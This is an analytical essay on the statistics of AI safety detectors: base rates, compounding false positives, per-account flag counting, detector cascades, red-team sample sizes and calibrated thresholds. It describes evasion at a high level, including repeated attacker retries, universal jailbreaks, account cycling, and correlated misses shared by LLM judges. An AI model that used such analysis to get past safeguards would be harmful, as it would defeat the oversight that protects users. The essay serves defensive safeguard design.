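Axelsson's limit comes from the officer's time and patience. An automatic intervention uses neither, so the cost to harmless users decides how much precision it needs. By the net benefit formula, intervening on all flagged exchanges beats doing nothing if

precision > B / (B + eH − A).

This is the same fraction as the threshold for a single exchange, but it applies to the average flag, so the weakest individual flags may still fall below it. With H at 10,000, the fallback in the earlier example needs a precision of about 0.001%, so it would be worthwhile even at a base rate of one in a million, where precision is 0.095%. A refusal that prevents 100 units of harm and does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user needs a precision of about 1%, so it would be worthwhile at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 but not at one in a million.

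Human review becomes expensive much sooner. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, finding one harmful exchange takes about an hour at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 88 hours at 1 in a million. A false positive also does more harm the longer it takes to reverse. A pause that ends after a second check delays the user for a moment, whereas a wrongful ban can block access for months.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes mild interventions. ChatGPT directs people who show signs of distress to crisis hotlines, and OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. A user who didn't need the hotline number loses little by seeing it. OpenAI writes that "to get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives" and, like Axelsson, compares the problem to testing for rare diseases.

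A company can also wait for more evidence before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from Axelsson's problem. Hackers are such a small share of users that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond.

### How rare harm is in chatbot traffic

Few companies publish base rates, and the available figures measure different things. The most recent comes from an accident at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's biological weapons detectors did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 check everything they had typed, and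 the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

Anthropic has also studied conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. AllMind's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* summarises the results for about 1.5 million conversations. These results measure the potential for harm, not confirmed harm. OpenAI describes its mental health figures as early estimates that may change materially.

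| Source | What it counted | Unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | High-risk biology, excluding internal use and safety tests | Transcripts per contractor exchange | 62 in 133 million (1 in 2.1 million) |
| AllMind | Severe potential to distort beliefs | Conversations | 1 in 1,300 |
| AllMind | Severe potential to distort value judgements | Conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| AllMind | Severe potential to distort actions | Conversations | 1 in 6,000 |
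| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% |
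| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Messages | 0.03% |

The base rate depends on whether users or messages are counted, as well as on the definition. Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among weekly users as among messages, since one such message in a week is enough to count the user. The two suicide figures can't be compared this way because only the message count includes implicit signs. A detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 32% on the suicide messages and 9% on the psychosis messages. The reported shares of users and messages all come from imperfect detectors too, so estimating a base rate from flags requires a statistical correction.

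None of these figures measures the share of public chatbot traffic that seeks help with weapons, cyberattacks or fraud. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes operations it disrupted but warns that they "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to calculate a rate. Anthropic also reports banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. It gives no total number of accounts from which to calculate a rate, and the bans include people in unsupported countries and other breaches of its terms.

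The base rate of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier examples is therefore an assumption. If the contractors' rate were typical, and all 62 transcripts counted as harmful, only about 1 flag in 2,300 would be correct. But contractors are a poor guide to the public because they were doing work that outside firms had hired them to do. The count also leaves out anything Sonnet 5 missed.

### How errors add up

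A false positive rate per exchange understates how many people experience a false positive, because people send many messages. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in n exchanges is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

At a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange, about 5% of harmless users get at least one over 100 exchanges, and 39% over 1,000. An AI agent that works for hours can go through that many exchanges in a single task. To keep the share of affected users below 1% over 1,000 exchanges, the company would need a rate of about 0.001%, fifty times lower. An error budget should therefore specify whether it applies to exchanges, tasks or users.

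Repetition helps attackers in the same way, because they need only one miss and can keep trying. With a miss rate of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one miss in 100 tries. Half of all attackers would succeed within 69 tries, and 95% within 299. But the detector flags such an attacker 99 times, on average, before the first miss. If the company treats every exchange separately, it can't use those flags to stop the next attempt.

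### When errors cluster

Real errors are not independent. If a virologist's question triggers a detector, their next question probably will too. Suppose that 1 user in 1,000 works on a subject that the detector flags half the time, and that it never flags other harmless users. The average false positive rate is still 0.05%, but over 100 exchanges only 0.1% of users get a false positive, compared with 5% under independence. Each of them gets about 50. The total number of false positives is the same, but the service is close to unusable for the few people who get them.

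Misses cluster too. Suppose one attacker in ten has a method that works 10% of the time, and the others have nothing that works. The average miss rate is still 1%, but only about 10% of attackers succeed within 100 tries, compared with 63% if every try had an independent 1% chance of success. Those who succeed get about ten answers each. In general, at the same average error rate, differences between people mean that fewer of them ever see an error, and those who do see more errors each.

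This calculation assumes that an attacker's chances are the same on every try. But attackers learn from flags and reword whatever the detector caught, so their chances can rise with each attempt. Assuming independence may therefore also understate the risk.

Which pattern is more dangerous depends on how many answers an attack requires. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. If the detector independently misses 1% of tries, collecting 30 answers would take about 3,000 tries and trigger about 2,970 flags. An attacker with a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on many different questions, could get all 30 with few or no flags. Anthropic therefore prioritizes stopping universal jailbreaks and pays outside testers up to $45,000 for each new one. It acknowledges that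 someone might instead get a detailed plan in a single session, in which case one miss could be enough.

Clustering has one advantage for the defender. Many of the jailbreaks testers found exploit overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one weakness may also block jailbreaks that nobody has discovered.

### Counting flags by account

An attacker draws an average of 99 flags before the first miss, and a company that counts flags by account can act on them. If it suspends an account at a set number of flags, an attacker gets an answer only if a miss comes before the flag that causes the suspension. The table assumes independent errors and uses the 1% miss rate and 0.05% false positive rate from above.

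| Flags before suspension | Attackers who get at least one answer | Harmless users suspended within 1,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9.6% | almost none |

Suspending accounts at the fifth flag cuts the attacker's chance from 63% to about 5% and suspends only about 1 harmless user in 6,000. No threshold on single exchanges could achieve both with the same detector.

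The method works because repeated flags are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose 1 account in 1,000,000 belongs to an attacker, and the detector has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. A single flag raises the probability that the user is an attacker to about 0.1%. If the detector also flags the next exchange, the probability rises to 47%, and a third flag in a row brings it to 99.9%.

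Repeated flags are much weaker evidence when false positives cluster. If a harmless user has a 50% chance of a second flag after the first, because the subject is the same, the probability that a user with two flags is harmful is only 0.18%. The virologist would reach five flags within days. A company should therefore give less weight to several flags on one topic than to flags on unrelated topics, and have a person review the account before closing it.

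Appeals offer a partial check on such mistakes. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 bans, which is about 11% of the appeals and equal to 0.4% of the number of bans it imposed in that period. Neither percentage is a false positive rate, because some wrongly banned people never appeal and some who appeal did break the rules.

Attackers can respond by opening new accounts. If each account lasts for three flags, an attacker needs about 23 accounts for an even chance of getting one answer. The protection then depends on how well the company can make accounts costly or recognise that they belong to one person. Charging for blocked requests, as Anthropic does in three categories, raises the cost of each attempt.

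Counting flags also requires the company to record them. On the contractor platforms, the setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, according to The Next Web. For eleven months every exchange there went unchecked, so there were no flags to count against any account. A miss rate measured on a working detector does not include failures of this kind. Anthropic concluded from the discovery that it is more likely to have other, similar problems it doesn't know about.

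## Probability and cost: detectors in series

A cascade combines evidence from two detectors about a single exchange, whereas counting flags by account combines one detector's evidence across many exchanges. How much a cascade helps depends on each detector's accuracy and running cost, and on whether the two make the same mistakes.

### The recall, false positive rate and cost of a cascade

Let r₁ and f₁ be the shares of harmful and harmless exchanges that the first detector escalates. Let r₂ and f₂ be the shares of the escalated harmful and harmless exchanges that the second detector flags. The intervention applies only if an exchange passes both thresholds, so

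recall = r₁ × r₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂.

Every exchange incurs the cost of the first check, c₁, and escalated exchanges also incur the cost of the second, c₂. With a base rate of π,

average cost = c₁ + [πr₁ + (1 − π)f₁] × c₂.

The term in square brackets is the escalation rate. When harm is rare, this rate is almost equal to f₁, so harmless traffic accounts for nearly all spending on the second detector.

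Suppose the first detector escalates 99% of harmful exchanges and 5% of harmless ones, and the second flags 95% of the escalated harmful exchanges and 1% of the escalated harmless ones. The table tracks 1,000,000 exchanges through the cascade.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 |
| Escalated by the first detector | 99 | 49,995 |
| Flagged by the second detector | 94 | 500 |

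Recall is 94% and the false positive rate is 0.05%. If the first check costs one hundredth as much as the second and escalates 5% of inputs, the average cost per input is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06 of a second check. Halving the escalation rate would cut this average by about 40%, whereas making the first check free would cut it by about 17%.

Engineers used the same design to find faces in photographs, where nearly every patch contains no face. In *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, Viola and Jones trained each stage for a very high detection rate and a modest false positive rate. Saberian and Vasconcelos explain that the early stages reject most of the image, so the average computation stays low even if the later stages are very complex.

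### When two detectors make the same mistakes

The formulas hold only if r₂ and f₂ are the second detector's rates on escalated exchanges, which can differ from its rates on ordinary traffic. Suppose the 1% false positive rate in the example was measured on all harmless exchanges. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the second would also flag 1% of the harmless exchanges that the first escalates, and the cascade's false positive rate would be 5% × 1% = 0.05%. But if all of the second detector's false positives fell among those escalated exchanges, it would flag 20% of them, and the cascade's rate would be 5% × 20% = 1%. The cascade would still save money, but it would produce as many false positives as the second detector alone.

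A weak correlation is enough to do much of this damage. For two detectors with overall false positive rates f and g, the share of harmless exchanges that both flag is

fg + φ√[f(1 − f)g(1 − g)],

where φ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 5% and 1%, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint rate from 0.05% to 0.27%, and a correlation of 0.44 already means complete overlap. The product fg is so small when errors are rare that even a little correlation swamps it.

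Repeating a medical test can produce strongly correlated errors. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives results for patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of 1,299 patients without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time, and 63 of those tested positive again. Of the 1,170 who first tested negative, 48 tested positive the second time. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have tested positive twice instead of 63.

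Two chatbot detectors are likely to share errors for a similar reason: the words in a virologist's question can trigger both. Correlation slightly improves recall on harmful exchanges, because a second detector that tends to catch the same attacks as the first will miss fewer of those it receives. In the example, this could raise recall from 94% to at most 95%, a small gain compared with the harm of twenty times as many false positives.

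A second detector helps most when it has information that the first lacks. Qian proves that if certain safe and fatal tasks look identical in a detector's input, it lets through the same share of each, regardless of training. Two detectors that read only the model's answer would therefore both miss the "food flavorings" attack.

### Dividing the misses between the detectors

A first detector that escalates 80% of attacks caps the cascade's recall at 80%, because the second detector never receives the attacks the first one misses. Each additional stage lowers that limit. Twenty stages that each keep 99.9% of the harmful items they receive would keep 98% overall, but twenty that each keep 99% would keep only 82%.

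For small miss rates, the cascade's miss rate is roughly the sum of the two detectors' miss rates. A company with a miss budget of 6% can therefore split it into, for example, 1% for the first detector and 5% for the second. The table compares three splits, assuming independent errors and bell-curve scores that match the example detectors. Cost is relative to running the second detector on everything.

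| Misses at first detector, per 100 harmful | Misses at second detector | False positives per 1,000,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 500 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 3 | 330 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 500 | 2.0% |

Giving the first detector more of the miss budget always saves money, because it then escalates fewer cases to the second check. An even division produces the fewest false positives here, but only because the two detectors separate harmful from harmless equally well. A cheap detector is usually weaker, so each extra miss it is allowed removes a smaller proportion of its false positives. If the centres of the first detector's two bell curves were 3 standard deviations apart instead of 4, allowing it three misses rather than one would halve its false positives instead of cutting them by almost two thirds. The weaker the first detector is, the smaller its share of the miss budget should be, unless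 the second check is very expensive.

The threshold rule from decision theory gives the same advice in terms of losses. Here c₂ is in the same unit as the other losses, and r₂ and f₂ are the second detector's rates for exchanges with the score in question. Escalating an exchange costs c₂ and risks a needless intervention, f₂B, if the exchange is harmless. If it is harmful, escalation prevents r₂(eH − A) of harm on average. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds

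(c₂ + f₂B) / [f₂B + r₂(eH − A)].

Suppose a miss is as bad as 100 needless refusals, and running the second check is a hundredth as bad as one needless refusal. If the second detector catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the company should escalate an exchange when the probability that it is harmful exceeds about 0.02%. Refusing without a second check would require a probability of about 1%. If 1 in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, the company should therefore escalate any exchange that is at least about twice as likely as average to be harmful.

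### Both, either or the average

A cascade intervenes only when both detectors flag an exchange. A company could instead intervene when either one does, or average their scores and apply one threshold to the result. The next table compares these rules at the same 94% recall, assuming the same bell curves and independent errors.

| Rule | False positives per 1,000,000 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second detector alone | 7,900 | 100% |
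| Either may flag | 1,050 | 101% |
| Both must flag, misses divided evenly | 330 | 2.8% |
| Average of both scores, on all traffic | 25 | 101% |
| Average of both scores, on escalated exchanges only | fewer than 40 | 6% |

Averaging the two detectors' scores does best because it keeps information that separate thresholds discard. An exchange that scores just below one threshold and far above the other is probably harmful, and an average can reflect that. Averaging scores only for the exchanges that the first detector escalates costs far less and keeps most of the benefit.

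The advantage shrinks when the scores are correlated. At a correlation of 0.5 within each group, averaging the scores on all traffic would produce about 1,200 false positives instead of 25. A plain average also gives a poor detector as much weight as a good one. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* that averaging halves both the gain when the second score is better and the damage when it is worse, compared with using the second score alone.

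Intervening when either detector flags an action mainly reduces misses, but it fails when both detectors miss the same action. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this on 560 dangerous actions by AI agents, such as leaking credentials, that a safeguard should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. They both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 hand-written text patterns missed 13.4% alone, but only 1.3% got past both the patterns and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. The misses of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as those of judges from the same company.

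The patterns were less accurate than the judges but still useful, because they failed on different actions. They missed 53% of actions involving cloud systems, which they did not target. Adding patterns for cloud systems caught 17 more of those actions, but all four judges in the study had already caught all 17. On a collection of risky code from another research team, the overlap between patterns and judges was about midway between independence and the maximum possible. No attacker adapted to the safeguards in these tests, and an attacker who knew the patterns could avoid them all.

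The choice between "both" and "either" also depends on prices. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, simulates a system in which a small language model drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. A missed error costs $50, a needless review costs $0.42, and 2% of queries contain an error. These are assumed figures. One detector reads a feature of the model's internal activations, and the other is a hand-written sentence parser that fails on 5% of queries. For a rule with recall r and false positive rate f, the expected cost per query is

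0.02 × (1 − r) × $50 + 0.98 × f × $0.42.

With no detector, errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries. The internal detector alone reduces this to $8.96, with about 99.1% recall and no false positives. Requiring both the internal detector and the parser to flag an error limits recall to 94%, so misses alone would cost $60. Intervening when either one flags an error adds the parser's false alarms, and Munigety finds that this also costs more than using the internal detector alone.

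Munigety then concludes that "either" wins when a miss costs little relative to a false positive, and "both" wins when a miss costs much more. The formula implies the opposite, because "either" has the higher recall, and recall matters more as the cost of a miss rises. Munigety's own sensitivity test also supports the opposite conclusion. "Either" became the lowest-cost rule when 20% of queries contained errors, and more frequent errors increase the weight on misses exactly as a higher cost per miss does.

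Suppose that adding a second detector and requiring both to agree prevents false positives on 1% of harmless items but misses another 6% of harmful ones. At Munigety's 2% error rate, this is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 8 times as bad as a false positive, far below the simulated ratio of 119. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it is worthwhile up to a ratio of about 1,700. Requiring agreement therefore suits rare harms much better than common ones, although even a rare harm can be serious enough to make a single detector the better choice.

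### Which exchanges to escalate

It seems natural to send the second detector whatever the first is least sure about. The idea goes back to Chow, who in 1957 described a rule for when a pattern-recognition machine should decline to decide, and analysed the resulting trade-off between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a mistake carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c, the machine should decline whenever the probability that its best guess is wrong exceeds c. For two categories, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as declining when the probability of one category lies between c and 1 − c. At c = 0.2, the machine decides by itself only when that probability is below 20% or above 80%.

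A safeguard's two kinds of error are not equally bad, which moves the band of probabilities in which a second check is worthwhile. Suppose again that the loss is 100 for a miss, 1 for a needless refusal and 0.01 for a second check, and that the check is always right. Checking beats answering when the probability of harm is above 0.01%, and beats refusing when it is below 99%. The check is most valuable at about 1%, where answering and refusing each have an expected loss of about 0.99. At 50%, refusing has an expected loss of only 0.5, so checking helps less. A system that escalates the exchanges closest to 50% would therefore check the wrong ones.

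Chow's rule also requires accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and that separate thresholds for each category work better. A poorly calibrated detector may assign high confidence to the exchanges it gets wrong.

Another problem is that Chow's rule takes no account of how good the second detector is. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for a cascade of two models when all mistakes cost the same. An item should go to the second model if

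P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c,

where c is the cost of the second model. If the second model is equally accurate on every item, only the first model's confidence varies, and escalating the least confident items is optimal. Chow's rule is the special case in which the second model is always right.

The first detector's confidence can be a misleading guide to which inputs to escalate to the second. Suppose the first detector has a 55% chance of being right about an ambiguous chemistry question, and the second has a 57% chance. On a coded request, the first has an 80% chance and the second a 98% chance. The first detector is less sure about the chemistry question, but escalating it raises the chance of a correct classification by only 2 percentage points, compared with 18 for the coded request.

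Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three situations in which this matters, using image recognition:

- The second model was a specialist, trained on every dog picture but only a few of the others. Escalating by confidence sent it many pictures of other things, on which it did badly.
- Some categories had random labels. Both models were reduced to guessing there, so escalating those images wasted the second model's time.
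- The training data contained few examples of some categories that were common in the test. The larger model coped better with them, but the smaller model's confidence did not identify where its help was needed.

In all three cases, the researchers did better by training a small network to predict, from the first model's output, whether the second model would improve on it. When the second model was a good generalist, confidence worked about as well.

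All three situations probably arise in chatbot safeguards too. A second detector trained on biology may not help detect cyberattacks. If the written policy is so vague that human labellers disagree, a more expensive detector may do no better than a cheap one. New attacks also make live traffic differ from the training data.

If the number of second checks is fixed, they are best used on the exchanges where a check is expected to reduce the loss most. Researchers who study how to supervise possibly untrustworthy AI agents also have to allocate limited review. Estimating how much a check will reduce the loss requires examples that both detectors have scored and for which the right answer is known. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that even their small network could fit its training examples closely and then fail on new ones, and a company with few confirmed attacks has little data to prevent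 this.

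## Statistics: measuring error rates when harm is rare

A shortage of confirmed attacks also makes it hard to tell whether a detector is within its error budget. A company can count its flags exactly, but it has to estimate the false positive rate, the miss rate and the base rate from samples, which need to be larger when errors are rarer.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose a detector makes no errors in n independent trials. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

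A company needs about 6,000 harmless exchanges without a single flag to show that the false positive rate is below 0.05%, and about 300 harmful exchanges, all caught, to show that the miss rate is below 1%. If one error occurs in a sample of n exchanges, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the samples have to grow to about 9,500 and 470 respectively.

Good detectors often fail tests this small. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.025%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of flagging none of 6,000 harmless exchanges. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the test needs about 39,000 exchanges and must allow up to 12 flags.

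Harmless exchanges are easy to collect because they make up nearly all traffic, and reviewers need to read only the few that the detector flags. Public collections such as WildChat, which Cunningham and colleagues used, also supply them. Harmful exchanges are much harder to find. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would have to search about 3 million exchanges to find 300, so testing with attacks written for the purpose takes far less work. The measured miss rate then applies only to those attacks, which may differ from the ones that real attackers use.

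### What red-team tests can show

In a red-team test, people attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides, meaning one in which no attack succeeds. The calculation compares the hypothesis that attacks succeed at some rate p with the hypothesis that they succeed at half that rate. A clean result is more likely at the lower rate, and the odds in favour of that rate should be multiplied by the ratio of the result's probabilities under the two hypotheses. With 520 prompts, the size of a popular test set called AdvBench, this ratio is about 14 if p is 1%, but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%.

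The table gives the number of prompts needed for different claims, assuming that none of them succeeds.

| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Success rate is below p, with 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

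The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough to support every claim at 1% but only the weakest one at 0.1%. The shift in odds a company needs depends on how bad it considers each kind of mistake. If it considers releasing an unsafe system 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds, it needs evidence that shifts the odds by a factor of 100.

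Comparing two versions of a safeguard takes more data. A company needs about 3,679 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1% to 0.5%.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test sets often contain many variations on one template. If prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones. Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt from an early model, Claude 2, and reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a harmful response. Kaur points out that the share of harmful responses, which is what matters to users, can't be calculated from those numbers.

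A tester who adjusts each attempt after seeing the last has likewise run only one trial, even after a hundred prompts. But that one trial can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose skilled testers would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail to break a system, the odds that it is acceptable rise by a factor of 9. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 fixed prompts to provide the same evidence at a rate of 0.1%. The two percentages are invented. To measure the first, a company would have to have the testers attack a system it knows is unsafe, and Kaur writes that almost no laboratory reports such a result.

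### What the flag rate reveals

The flag rate is an average of recall r and the false positive rate f, weighted by the base rate π:

flag rate = πr + (1 − π)f.

Any detector that is better than chance has a higher recall than false positive rate, so its false positive rate can't exceed its flag rate. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The base rate also can't exceed the flag rate divided by recall. For that traffic, the base rate would be at most 0.053% if recall were 95%, but it could be as high as 1% if recall were 5%.

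If a company knows both recall and the false positive rate, it can solve the equation for the base rate:

π = (flag rate − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. In the opening example, the detector flagged 0.1095% of traffic, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 95%. The formula gives (0.1095% − 0.1%)/(95% − 0.1%), or about 0.01%, the true base rate.

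The correction works well when harm is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a detector that looks for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents. The detector flagged 26.1% of the skills, and the corrected estimate was close, at 26.5%, because misses and false positives almost cancelled out.

When harm is rare, a small error in the false positive rate causes a large error in the estimated base rate. If the company in the example believed that its false positive rate was 0.09% instead of 0.1%, it would estimate twice the true base rate. If it believed 0.11%, its estimate would be negative. Even if it knew recall and the flag rate exactly, it would need about 1.7 million labelled harmless exchanges to estimate the base rate to within half of its true value.

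*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arose because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 uninfected people.

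A company can avoid much of this problem by having people read the flagged exchanges. If they find that 95 of the 1,095 flags are correct, and recall is 95%, the traffic contains about 95/0.95 = 100 harmful exchanges. This estimate depends on recall but not on the false positive rate. If the detector catches only half of the harmful exchanges in live traffic, the true number is 190.

### Auditing the traffic that passed

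A low flag rate can mean that there is little harm or that the detector misses most of it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checks the work of AI agents handling transactions. The model caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one setting it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover the base rate from zero flags.

Auditors therefore have to read some of the exchanges that the detector let through. Random sampling is slow because so few of these are harmful, only 5 of 998,905 in the opening example, or about 1 in 200,000. By the rule of three, auditors would have to read 300,000 randomly chosen exchanges and find no harmful ones to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are harmful.

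Auditors can work more efficiently by concentrating on exchanges with high scores. With the bell curves used earlier, the 9,000 exchanges just below the threshold contain about four of the five misses. Auditors could read all of those and a random 1 in 100 of the rest, counting each miss in the second group as 100 misses. On average, this gives the right total from about 19,000 readings instead of a million. But an attack that completely evades the detector gets a low score, so it falls in the group that auditors barely sample. A second detector that uses different information can help them choose what to read there.

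### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

A company that tries many thresholds and keeps the one that looks best may simply have picked a lucky one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, describe a procedure that allows for this. To limit the miss rate to 5%, a company would:

1. Collect a calibration set of labelled attacks that played no part in training the detector.
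2. List the candidate thresholds before looking at those attacks.
3. Calculate a p-value for each threshold, which is the chance of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were exactly 5%.
4. Accept the thresholds with p-values below a chosen level, such as 10%, after allowing for the number of thresholds tested.
5. Use the accepted threshold that flags the fewest harmless exchanges.

The table shows an invented example with 300 attacks.

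| Threshold | Misses | p-value | Harmless exchanges flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.003% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 9 | 6.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.4 | 12 | 26% | 0.1% |

The company starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first one that fails, which is 0.4, so it uses 0.3. Although the detector missed only 4% of the attacks at 0.4, that result is too likely to be luck. Testing in a fixed order needs no further correction. If the candidates have no obvious order, the company can divide the 10% by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each would need a p-value below 0.5%, which allows 5 misses among 300 attacks instead of 9.

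The procedure has at most a 10% chance of accepting any threshold whose true miss rate is above 5%. This holds however poor the detector, if the calibration attacks and future attacks are independent draws from the same population. If the detector is too poor, no threshold passes. The procedure can also test several limits together, such as one on misses and one on false positives. Pona and colleagues use it to limit how often a cascade calls its second detector.

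Conformal risk control is simpler but gives a weaker guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, in effect count the next attack as a miss before it arrives. For a miss-rate limit α and n calibration attacks, the company uses the highest threshold at which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 300 attacks and a 5% limit, this allows 14 misses, so the threshold of 0.4 would qualify. The method guarantees a miss rate of at most 5% on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but the set it actually drew may give a threshold with a higher miss rate. When the researchers used the method to find growths in images of the gut, with a limit of 10%, the average miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so the rate must have exceeded 10% in many of the splits.

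### Guarantees for guardrails

Some detectors return only "block" or "allow", so they have no threshold to adjust. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* instead adjusts the instructions given to the language model that does the screening. One version of the method generates 20 sets of instructions and applies Learn then Test to them. Another repeatedly revises the instructions based on the results, with restricted access to the calibration set so that it can't fit the instructions to those examples.

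The researchers tried both methods on four datasets, covering attempts to hijack a model with hidden or direct instructions, leaks of confidential instructions and leaks of personal data. The calibration sets contained between 140 and 903 attacks. The limits on missed attacks were 10%, 20% and 30% for the hijacking datasets and 30% for the leak datasets, each with 90% confidence. Every accepted set of instructions stayed within its limit on new test data. The fixed list of 20 produced no acceptable instructions in 4 of 12 hijacking tests, while rewriting produced them in all 12. The researchers also ran the rewriting method on 50 random splits of one dataset with a 20% limit. It found acceptable instructions in 49 splits, and all 49 met the limit.

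These limits are far looser than an AI company would want. With the strictest limit, 10%, and the newer of two screening models, the rewriting method missed only 1% of attacks in the larger hijacking dataset but blocked 22% of the harmless inputs. The detectors in Cunningham and colleagues' experiments refused about 0.1%.

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, limit the false omission rate, which is the harmful share of everything that a detector lets through. They tested fast models that return a score instead of text, along with some older detectors, on six datasets. Four concerned safety and two concerned document search, where the costly error is discarding a relevant document. They compared three ways to choose a threshold for limits between 5% and 50%:

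| Method | Share of measurable cases over the limit | Average excess, in percentage points | Cases without an acceptable threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the score as a probability | 42% | 7.1 | not applicable |
| Use the best threshold that met the limit on the calibration set | 51.7% | 1.2 | 73 of 282 |
| Learn then Test | 7.8% | 0.1 | 129 of 282 |

Trusting a detector's scores sometimes let through far too much harm. On one moderation dataset with a 15% limit, 60.9% of what one detector let through was harmful. Trusting the scores could also be too cautious. On another moderation dataset, a detector called Jev let through 69% of harmless requests when the researchers trusted its scores and 97% when they used Learn then Test, which still stayed within the limit. Learn then Test provides a guarantee, but it often yields no threshold. At a 5% limit, it found one in only 10 of 47 cases.

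Conformal risk control requires an error measure that never rises as the detector becomes stricter, so it does not directly apply to the false omission rate, the share of passed exchanges that are harmful. That share can rise because a stricter threshold also removes harmless exchanges. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes a workaround that assigns each example its worst loss at the current threshold or any stricter one, which makes the method more cautious.

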